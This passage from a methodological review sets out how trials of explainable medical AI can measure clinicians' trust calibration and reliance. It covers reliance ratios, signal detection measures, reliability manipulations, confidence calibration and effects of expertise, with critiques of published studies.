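Unpublished cases from a hospital's own archive avoid most of these problems, as long as the developers didn't train the AI on them and the trial's clinicians didn't treat the patients. If investigators do use published cases, they should ask clinicians after each one whether they recognised it. Clinicians who remember a diagnosis don't need the AI or its explanation, so including their decisions on those cases makes any effect look smaller, even though random assignment will spread the recognised cases evenly across the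 arms. Investigators can repeat the analysis without those decisions if clinicians in every arm report whether they recognised the case before they learn the correct diagnosis.

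## How can a trial show whether trust follows the AI's reliability?

A trial that scores clinicians separately when the AI is right and when it is wrong already has much of the data it needs to study trust calibration. But an explanation can raise trust, reliance and accuracy together without helping clinicians recognise wrong answers. Investigators therefore need measures that show whether clinicians have become better at judging the AI or only follow it more often.

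### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants about it, but their questions vary widely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance, but researchers define these in many different ways.

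Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers, 54 of them students, how much they trusted an AI that looks for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment in which 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI, measured trust with a published questionnaire called TrAAIT. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians how reliable an AI had been and what they thought of AI in general.

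| Study | What clinicians rated | When they rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | Trust in the AI, from 0 to 5 | At the start, after each patient and at the end |
| *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* | Trust in the AI, on TrAAIT's five-point scale | After each block of five cases |
| Vinas and colleagues | Reliability of the AI, from 1 to 5, and 20 statements about AI in general | Once, after 60 patients |

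Clinicians' general attitudes to AI are worth recording before a trial because they may help explain why clinicians respond differently. They are a poor outcome measure, since an hour with one system is unlikely to change them much.

A single rating after the session can't show calibration either. The AI in Rainey and colleagues' study was right on only 12 of 21 examinations (57%). Average trust, rated out of 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, although 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating and may have differed from the rest. A fall makes sense for such a poor system, but nobody knows what score would be appropriate for an AI with that accuracy. The final score also doesn't show whether participants trusted the AI less on the nine examinations it got wrong.

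To show calibration, a trial has to measure trust at more than one level of reliability. If clinicians rate their trust after each patient, investigators can compare their ratings of right and wrong answers. The most useful question is "How likely is it that the AI's answer is correct?", answered from 0% to 100%, because the ratings are then in the same units as the AI's accuracy. Suppose clinicians in the answer-only arm rate right answers at 85% on average and wrong answers at 65%, while those in the explanation arm rate them at 85% and 50%. The explanation has lowered clinicians' trust in wrong answers without lowering their trust in right ones.

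Asking this on every case may make clinicians more critical. Investigators can check by leaving the question out for a random half of the clinicians in each arm and comparing the two halves' diagnoses.

Questionnaire answers also predict behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Vinas and colleagues found no detectable relationship between how reliable physicians thought the AI was and how they treated patients.

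### Measuring reliance from decisions

Five measures are in common use. All but agreement require clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement | final diagnoses that match the AI's / all diagnoses |
| Switching | changes to the AI's diagnosis / cases where the clinician first disagreed with the AI |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI answer − initial estimate) |
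| Correct switches | changes to the AI's diagnosis / cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right |
| Correct refusals | first diagnoses kept / cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong |

Agreement overstates reliance, because clinicians would often have reached the AI's diagnosis by themselves. Suppose unaided clinicians choose between melanoma and a harmless mole, and are correct on 75% of the cases the AI gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. They will match 75% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones without seeing the AI's answers. That 45-point gap comes entirely from the clinicians' own skill, but could be mistaken for well-calibrated trust. The gap is informative only when investigators compare it between the answer-only and explanation arms, because randomisation makes that skill equal on average.

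Measuring trust by how often clinicians switch their answers leaves out the cases where they already agreed with the AI. In the radiography study, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time after seeing the AI's diagnosis, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. But a switch can be a correction or a new mistake. Rainey and colleagues judged the direction by subtracting participants' accuracy before the AI's help from their accuracy after it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. These are net figures, so a gain of 13.4 points could mean that participants corrected 14 answers in 100 and spoiled almost none, or that they corrected 30 and spoiled 17.

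The baseline for that subtraction is also questionable. Participants made their first judgements on single X-ray images and their last on the whole examination, after seeing every view, so some of the gain may come from the extra views. Just before revealing the AI's diagnosis, the researchers had asked for a judgement of the whole examination. Those responses would have been a fairer baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

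Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's. If a sonographer first puts a foetus at 150 days, sees the AI's estimate of 170 and settles on 165, she has moved 15 of the 20 days between her first estimate and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.75. The measure can produce extreme values when those two estimates are close together. If she had started at 169 and ended at 172, the result would be 3, and if she had started at 170, it would be undefined. Investigators should decide before the trial how large the initial disagreement must be for a case to count, and whether to cap values below 0 and above 1.

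A higher weight isn't always better. If the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate fixed weight is

best weight = clinician's error variance / (clinician's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the clinician's typical error is 20 days and the AI's is 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. An average weight of 0.6 would then indicate under-reliance, and 0.95 over-reliance. Trust calibration depends on whether clinicians give the AI's estimate more weight in cases where it is better than their own. The small rise in average weight that Nicolson and colleagues observed doesn't show whether clinicians did this.

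A trial can also use a familiar diagnostic test as a benchmark for trust in the AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge vignettes of possible urinary tract infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. They presented the signal to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as an equally accurate result from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. If physicians revise their judgements less for the AI than for the dipstick, something other than accuracy explains the difference. Adding a third group that sees the AI's prediction with an explanation would show whether the explanation removes that difference.

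### Correct switches and correct refusals

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two ratios in the table, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both ratios include only cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 decisions in each arm, the AI is right on 800 cases and wrong on 200. Clinicians' initial answers are wrong on 200 of the cases the AI gets right, and correct on 100 of the cases it gets wrong.

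| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Correct refusals | 70 of 100 (70%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The explanation produced 30 more corrections and 15 more mistakes, so accuracy rose by 1.5 points. But the fall in correct refusals suggests that clinicians just became more willing to change their minds, whether or not the AI was right. If the explanation had helped them judge the AI's answers, the rate of correct switches could have risen without a fall in the rate of correct refusals. A paper that reported only correct switches would make the explanation look like a clear success.

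*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found a similar trade-off. Correct switches were more common when explanations included examples than when they listed only the important features (99% confidence interval for the difference, 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points). Correct refusals were less common with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval, 1.0 to 24.6 points lower). The intervals are very wide and the two comparisons use different control groups, but both results are consistent with examples making participants more willing to follow the AI.

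The ratios leave out cases where the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first or both right, although a confusing explanation might lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. The denominators can also be small. In the invented trial, a clinician who judged 40 cases would have about eight chances to make a correct switch and four to make a correct refusal, so investigators should pool decisions across clinicians rather than compute a ratio for each person.

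### Readier to follow, or better at judging?

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In this model, a clinician judges how plausible each AI answer is and follows it if its plausibility passes her threshold. Right answers look more plausible on average, but some wrong answers look more plausible than some right ones. An explanation can widen the difference in plausibility between right and wrong answers, which helps her tell them apart, or it can lower her threshold, so that she follows more answers of both kinds.

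The distance between right and wrong answers is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold is *c*:

- d′ = *z*(share of right answers followed) − *z*(share of wrong answers followed)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right answers followed) + *z*(share of wrong answers followed)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the clinician can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a lower *c* means she is more willing to follow the AI.

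In the next invented example, an appropriate decision means following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers followed | 40% | 60% |
| Appropriate decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 76% | 80% |
| Appropriate decisions if the AI is right 60% of the time | 72% | 70% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |
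| Threshold, *c* | −0.29 | −0.77 |

The explanation lowered the clinicians' threshold for following the AI but did not improve their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since d′ fell slightly. If the threshold alone had moved, clinicians who followed 90% of right answers would have followed about 57% of wrong ones, close to the 60% in the table. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the explanation still raises appropriate decisions by four points, so a trial could report that it improved reliance. With the same clinicians and an AI that is right 60% of the time, the explanation reduces appropriate decisions.

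The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In this example, the gap between the two rates of following shrinks from 40 points to 30, which looks like a serious loss of calibration, but d′ hardly changes. With Explanation A in the table of 100 moles near the start, the gap stays at 25 points but d′ rises from 0.67 to 0.90. The measures disagree because moving a rate from 80% to 90% changes d′ more than moving it from 50% to 60%, while either move changes the gap by 10 points. Because d′ relies on the bell-curve model, which is an assumption, investigators should name their main measure in advance and publish both rates for every arm so that readers can calculate either measure.

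If clinicians rate how likely each AI answer is to be correct, investigators can calculate the area under the ROC curve for those ratings, with correct and incorrect AI answers in place of diseased and healthy patients. This avoids relying on a single threshold.

An unaided arm also gives a baseline for d′. The unaided clinicians who matched 75% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones have a d′ of 1.20, higher than in either arm of the example. So seeing the AI's answer can make clinicians worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because they stop working out the diagnosis for themselves.

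### An experiment with used-car buyers

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern in a preregistered experiment, though not with clinicians. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, excluding professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable or too high. All of them saw advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the advertisements, and half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw its written reasons.

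| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points (one-sided P = 0.025). Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, which they define as the correctness of the final decision. By that definition, people's reliance can improve without their catching more of the AI's errors, and participants with explanations overrode slightly fewer of its mistakes.

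The researchers tested directly whether explanations had a different effect on right advice than on wrong advice, which would have meant better discrimination, and found no evidence of a difference (P of about 0.4). The change was significant for right advice (first row, P = 0.007) and not for wrong advice (second row, P = 0.515), but one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that two effects differ. Converting the published rates gives a d′ of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so participants could barely tell right advice from wrong in either condition. They would have scored 75% by following all the advice, but the four groups scored between 62% and 67%.

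Mishra and colleagues also varied whether people saw two partial verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the car's specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see them followed more of the AI's right advice than people who could not (80.0% against 70.8%) and caught fewer of its errors (25.0% against 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its partial verdicts agreed, so people were treating agreement as confirmation when it gave no information about whether the AI was right. A medical AI that shows separate verdicts from a scan and a blood test could mislead doctors in the same way.

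The experiment is a good model for a clinical trial in that it had an answer-only arm, kept the final advice the same in every condition and reported results for right and wrong advice separately. But the participants were amateurs judging car prices, so we can't use the results to estimate how often radiologists would catch a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also recorded only one decision per advertisement, so they measured whether participants agreed with the advice but not whether they switched their answer after seeing it.

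### Varying the AI's reliability

The measures so far compare right and wrong answers from one AI. A clinician also needs to know how much to trust a system overall, and whether it is less reliable for some patients. To test whether clinicians judge this correctly, investigators have to vary the AI's reliability.

| What varies | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between systems | Some clinicians get an AI that is right 90% of the time, others one that is right 60% of the time | Needs separate groups, or the same clinicians may confuse the systems |
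| Reliability between kinds of case | The AI is right on 95% of adult scans and 70% of children's scans | The AI's weak cases may also be hard for clinicians |
| Reliability over time | The AI gets worse halfway through, as it might when a hospital buys a new scanner | Clinicians need enough cases to notice, and fatigue sets in meanwhile |

Investigators then cross reliability with explanation, so that some clinicians see explanations at each level of reliability and others don't. The analysis fits

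trust = *a* + *b* × reliability + *c* × explanation + *d* × (reliability × explanation)

where explanation is 1 if the clinician sees one and 0 otherwise. The slope *b* shows how much trust rises with reliability in the answer-only arm. With an explanation, the slope is *b* + *d*, so *d* is the explanation's effect on calibration. Invented ratings on a five-point scale show why it matters.

| Display | Trust in an AI that is right 60% of the time | Trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time | Rise |
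|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| With heat map | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| With written reasons | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Heat maps raise clinicians' trust by the same amount whether the AI system is good or bad. Written reasons lower average trust but double the slope of trust against reliability, because they help clinicians recognize the weak system. Researchers who compared only average trust would therefore choose heat maps.

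Measures of reliance need a further check, because clinicians will follow a larger share of a more reliable AI's answers even if they have learned nothing about the system. Clinicians who follow 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones will follow 76% of all answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 64% from one that is right 60% of the time. The 12-point difference arises only because the better AI gives more right answers. Investigators should therefore compare the two reliability levels separately for right and wrong answers. Clinicians who have learned to distrust the weaker system will follow a smaller share of both.

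Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave an early example of this design in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, the non-medical experiment described earlier. They used the AI's confidence in each case as the measure of its reliability. This requires only one AI system to cover every level of reliability, but it works only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. In the radiography study, the AI was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis for one patient, so a clinician who trusted it most when it was most confident would have made a serious mistake.

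*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested four formats of explanation (a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text), each at high and low AI reliability. Each of the 22 general practitioners worked through eight blocks of five lung cases, one block for each combination of format and reliability. Each case had three possible diagnoses. The researchers set reliability by how often the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, and they varied the order of the blocks between participants.

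Average trust was 4.66 out of 5 in the high-reliability blocks and 2.72 in the low-reliability blocks. It also varied by format, from 3.02 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text. But there was no sign that trust followed reliability more closely in some formats than in others (the interaction between format and reliability had an *F* value of 0.53, where values near 1 are typical of chance).

The results can't show whether explanations improve calibration, because every block included an explanation. The rise in trust from 2.72 to 4.66 might have been just as large with the AI's answer alone. With 22 participants, the trial could also have missed a real difference between explanation formats. The paper doesn't give the AI's error rates, so readers can't compare the change in trust with the change in reliability.

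The paper reports a mean trust rating of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.10. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is about 1.12. To produce these figures, about 92% of the ratings would have to be 5 and nearly all the rest 1, yet the paper describes the data as close to a bell curve. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, so the large effect of reliability needs confirmation.

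The cases may have been too easy, since the doctors were correct 97.5% of the time with the reliable AI and 95.5% with the unreliable one. They evidently rejected almost all of the wrong suggestions, so the study couldn't have detected much improvement from any explanation. A trial like this needs cases hard enough that at least some clinicians accept wrong suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that varied reliability between groups. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations on six vignettes. The other could consult the same recommendations, but the investigators had inserted errors into three of them. A trial that also varied whether physicians saw an explanation would need four groups. The explanation would improve calibration if it reduced the harm from the inserted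 errors without reducing the benefit of the correct recommendations.

### Clinicians may not notice how reliable the AI is

When reliability changes over time or between systems, clinicians have to learn how good the AI is. In two experiments on treatment decisions, Vinas and colleagues found that 223 physicians mostly failed to learn this, even when they found out what happened to each patient.

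Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was ineffective, and 70% recovered with or without it.

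| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (105 physicians): patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| First experiment: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Second experiment (118 physicians): patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Second experiment: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

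After 60 patients, physicians still believed that the drug worked better in patients the AI had picked out. The first group rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, although its labels were no better than chance.

The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label, so they saw only about three go without it. Following an AI can also hide its mistakes in real diagnosis. A dermatologist who accepts an AI's judgment that a mole is harmless doesn't order the biopsy that could prove it wrong.

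Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. In a diagnostic trial, clinicians can check the AI's answer against the scan, so they may do better. The experiments also didn't include explanations. A useful follow-up would show some physicians the AI's reasons for each patient's label, to see whether poor reasons made them doubt the labels sooner.

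Investigators who vary reliability should therefore check whether clinicians noticed. At the end of each block, they can ask clinicians to estimate how many of the AI's answers were wrong. If clinicians give the same estimate for an AI that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, and trust them equally, they didn't notice the difference. If their estimates differ but their reliance doesn't, they noticed the difference but didn't act on it. An explanation would need to help clinicians recognize how reliable the AI is in the first case, and adjust their reliance to match in the second.

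### Confidence calibration is a separate outcome

A clinician's confidence in her own diagnoses can be perfectly calibrated even when her trust in the AI isn't. For example, a clinician might copy every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time and always say she is 80% sure. Her confidence would match her accuracy exactly, but she would never catch the AI's errors.

Liu and Wu used confidence calibration as a main outcome in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten vignettes and could revise their answers after seeing a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. The groups differed in what they were told about responsibility for errors. The control group got no special instructions, one group had full responsibility,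 and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, the software reminded physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Group | Diagnostic accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

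Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the control group, but the equal group had the worst confidence calibration and the dynamic group the best. Groups with similar reliance on the AI can evidently differ a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Because all four groups saw GPT-5.2's reasons, the trial doesn't test whether explanations affect revision rates or calibration.

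The size of the gaps depends on how the researchers calculated them. Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to 0–1, and accuracy, coded as 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if not. Suppose a physician is 70% confident on all ten cases and gets seven right. Her gap is 0.3 on each case she gets right and 0.7 on each one she gets wrong, which averages 0.42. But if the gap is calculated over the whole session, it is 0, because her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70%. A figure as low as 0.040 can hardly be an average over single cases, so it must come from comparing each physician's average confidence with her overall accuracy.

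Even then, the gap between confidence and accuracy is surprisingly low. A physician whose confidence is right in the long run will still have some lucky and some unlucky sets of ten cases, so her gap would typically be around 0.1. Overconfidence in some physicians may have cancelled out underconfidence in others. The researchers also asked physicians to rate their confidence again only if they had disagreed with the AI, so the results miss any confidence that physicians gained when the AI agreed with them.

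The session-wide gap has another weakness, because it ignores whether confidence is higher on the right cases. A physician who is certain of her seven correct diagnoses and has no confidence in her three mistakes also has a gap of 0, though her confidence is far more useful than a flat 70%. The Brier score distinguishes the two:

Brier score = average of (confidence − correctness)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the physician who always reports 70% confidence and 0 for the one who knows exactly which diagnoses are right. Trials that measure confidence should report the Brier score beside the session-wide gap, but should not treat either as evidence about trust in the AI.

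### Where the losses come from

When clinicians working with an AI do worse than they could, they may be following it too often or too rarely, or following it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two causes. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares people's results with those of a decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly.

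As an example of the split, suppose an AI diagnoses 100 moles and gets 80 right. Suppose also that an ideal reader of the images and the AI's output could sort its answers into 80 that look sound, 75 of them right, and 20 that look doubtful, 5 of them right. This reader would do best to follow the sound-looking answers and reject the doubtful ones, which gives 75 + 15 = 90 correct diagnoses. Three hypothetical clinicians fall short of this.

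| Clinician | AI answers followed | Correct diagnoses | Best possible score when following that many | Loss from misplaced reliance | Loss from failing to tell good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 100 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Dr Baker | 80 | 80 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Dr Chen | 90 | 78 | 85 | 5 | 7 |

Adams and Baker are equally accurate but have different problems. Adams follows every answer the AI gives, so she cannot score above 80. She needs a reason to reject some answers. Baker rejects the right number of answers, but she follows ten wrong ones and rejects ten right ones. Making her more or less trusting would not help, but an explanation that exposed the AI's errors might.

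Estimating what the ideal reader could achieve is the difficult part. In a real trial, investigators would need many cases to work out how well the images, the AI's answers and the explanations together predict the correct diagnosis. With few cases, the estimate will be rough, and if it is too high, clinicians will look worse than they are.

An explanation can help clinicians choose which AI answers to follow only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. The precision of Prinster and colleagues' boxes, for example, would not have helped even an ideal reader. Investigators can test for this difference before the trial, using the archive from which they select cases. They give a few experts a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and ask which are wrong, first without the explanations and then, for a fresh set of equal difficulty, with them. If the explanations don't help the experts even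 with unlimited time, a trial with busy clinicians is unlikely to find that they improve trust calibration, and the developers should change the display before anyone pays for the trial.

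## Which clinicians should take part, and how much do they differ?

An explanation that helps a dermatologist spot an AI's mistake may be of little use to a family doctor, so a trial's result depends on who takes part. Clinicians also differ within a specialty. In the foetal-age study, six of the ten clinicians improved when they saw the explanation and four got worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Much of that spread is probably chance, since each dermatologist judged only 16 images, but some may come from differences that investigators can measure before a trial, most obviously expertise in the task.

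### Why expertise matters

Task expertise is skill at the judgement clinicians make in the trial, not seniority. A young dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may be better at diagnosing them than a cardiologist with 30 years of experience.

Suppose an AI calls a mole a melanoma and gives its irregular border as the reason. A dermatologist can look at the border and decide whether it is irregular enough to matter. A clinician who has examined few moles largely has to trust the AI. But the dermatologist also has less to gain from the explanation, because she would have checked the border anyway. Expertise could therefore make an explanation more or less useful, so investigators can't assume a result from one group applies to another.

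### Radiologists and other physicians reading X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each participant judged eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. On four, chosen at random, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

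The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (P = 0.120). The two effects differ by only 2.3 points, and the published P values imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference from about −5 to 9 points. The study therefore doesn't show that arrows help non-experts more, although Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-experts benefited considerably.

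The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. When two groups start at different levels, which one seems to benefit more can depend on the scale. If an explanation raises non-experts from 80% to 86% and experts from 90% to 93%, non-experts gain twice as many percentage points, but both groups make 30% fewer errors. Investigators should choose the scale before they see the data.

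A larger problem is that the advice was always correct, and physicians answered by agreeing or disagreeing with it. As in the strep throat study, the results can't distinguish better diagnosis from greater willingness to follow advice.

The study does support distinguishing expertise from seniority. Radiologists had 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer after adjustment for other characteristics, while years of experience made no detectable difference. Expertise also depends on the case. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help even radiologists substantially, so a trial with experts needs some cases that experts find difficult.

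### Lay people, students and primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people with a much wider range of expertise. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below are from the preprint.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians and medical students |
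|---|---|---|
| Number | 623 | 153 physicians and 320 students |
| Task | Choose between melanoma and a harmless mole | Type the three most likely skin diseases |
| Images per person | 12 | 12 |
| AI's accuracy on those images | 83% | 79% on average |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | Physicians: 11.5% for the first diagnosis, 16.1% for any of the three |

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's answer and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or written reasons. To produce the written reasons, they gave their AI's answer, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, and asked it to justify that answer.

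The researchers tested each of the four displays in two orders. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer immediately and then reconsidered with it hidden.

For lay people, the table gives the change in accuracy after they saw the AI's output, in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
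| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the answer alone, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was (P = 0.032). With only two possible diagnoses, this means lay people agreed with the AI more often when they saw written reasons, whether it was right or wrong. By the break-even formula, they would be less accurate with written reasons than with the answer alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

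Lay people were also poor at judging the written reasons. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from similar images, and about 12 points more than from heat maps.

The physicians' results looked different.

| Display | Rise in accuracy of first diagnosis | Rise in accuracy of any of three |
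|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The evidence for this is weak. Clinicians scored 8.1 points lower with written reasons than with the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. If the score counts any of the three diagnoses, clinicians did best with heat maps.

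The answer-only group's larger gain also reflects its lower starting point. In the researchers' regression, physicians who later saw written reasons started about seven points ahead of those who saw only the answer, and the gap was about one point after both groups had seen the AI's output. A group that starts low by chance tends to improve more, regardless of what it is shown. The experiment provides no evidence that written reasons helped physicians, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

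### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes, because wrong answers changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by no more than about two percentage points in any arm. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Suppose a patient has Lyme disease. A physician first diagnoses ringworm, then changes her answer to psoriasis after the AI wrongly suggests it. Her accuracy is zero both before and after, even though the AI misled her.

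Only physicians who began with the right diagnosis could lose accuracy by following a wrong AI answer. The 153 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong answers each, or about 380 in total. If physicians began with the right diagnosis 11.5% of the time, that leaves about 44 decisions, and fewer are usable because some physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Physicians who began with the right diagnosis seem mostly to have kept it, which is encouraging, but the evidence is a few dozen decisions at most, spread over four displays.

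A better measure is how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. The paper doesn't report this, but the researchers could calculate it for each display because they recorded physicians' diagnoses before and after the AI's output. They should count wrong diagnoses in second or third place separately. Accuracy rose about twice as much when any of the three diagnoses could be correct as when only the first counted, which suggests that many physicians added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. Physicians could add a wrong answer in the same way without losing any accuracy.

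Xu and colleagues also count "deferential" participants, meaning people who got images right only when the AI was right. This label depends heavily on how hard the task is. Physicians had an unaided accuracy of 11.5% and saw 2.5 images on which the AI was wrong. Even if they ignored the AI completely, about 74% of them would get none of those images right (0.885 to the power of 2.5). For lay people, who saw two such images and had an unaided accuracy of 69.7%, the figure is about 9%.

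The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's output. Among lay people, accuracy was 65.8% for deferential participants and 72.5% for the rest. Less skilled people may well defer more, but they would be labelled deferential more often even if they never deferred.

### What the student group adds

The contrast between lay people and physicians can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people chose between melanoma and a harmless mole, while physicians had to name a disease from memory, with software that completed the names as they typed. The researchers also asked GPT-4V to write its explanations for a lay person in one study and for a medical expert in the other.

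The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which removes part of this problem. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points higher among people who rated their knowledge of skin disease as low. Deference did not rise or fall steadily with years of medical experience, which again suggests that investigators should measure knowledge of the task as well as seniority.

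But students probably know less about skin disease, so they would get the "deferential" label more often even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about lay people, who never attempted the physicians' task. Investigators could give physicians and students a few of the melanoma images too, then test whether written reasons affect the three groups differently on the same cases.

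### Confidence and order

The researchers also looked at whether participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Among physicians, confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.494 with written reasons and 0.084 without AI (P = 0.018 for the difference). Among lay people, written reasons weakened the match when the AI was wrong (P < 0.001).

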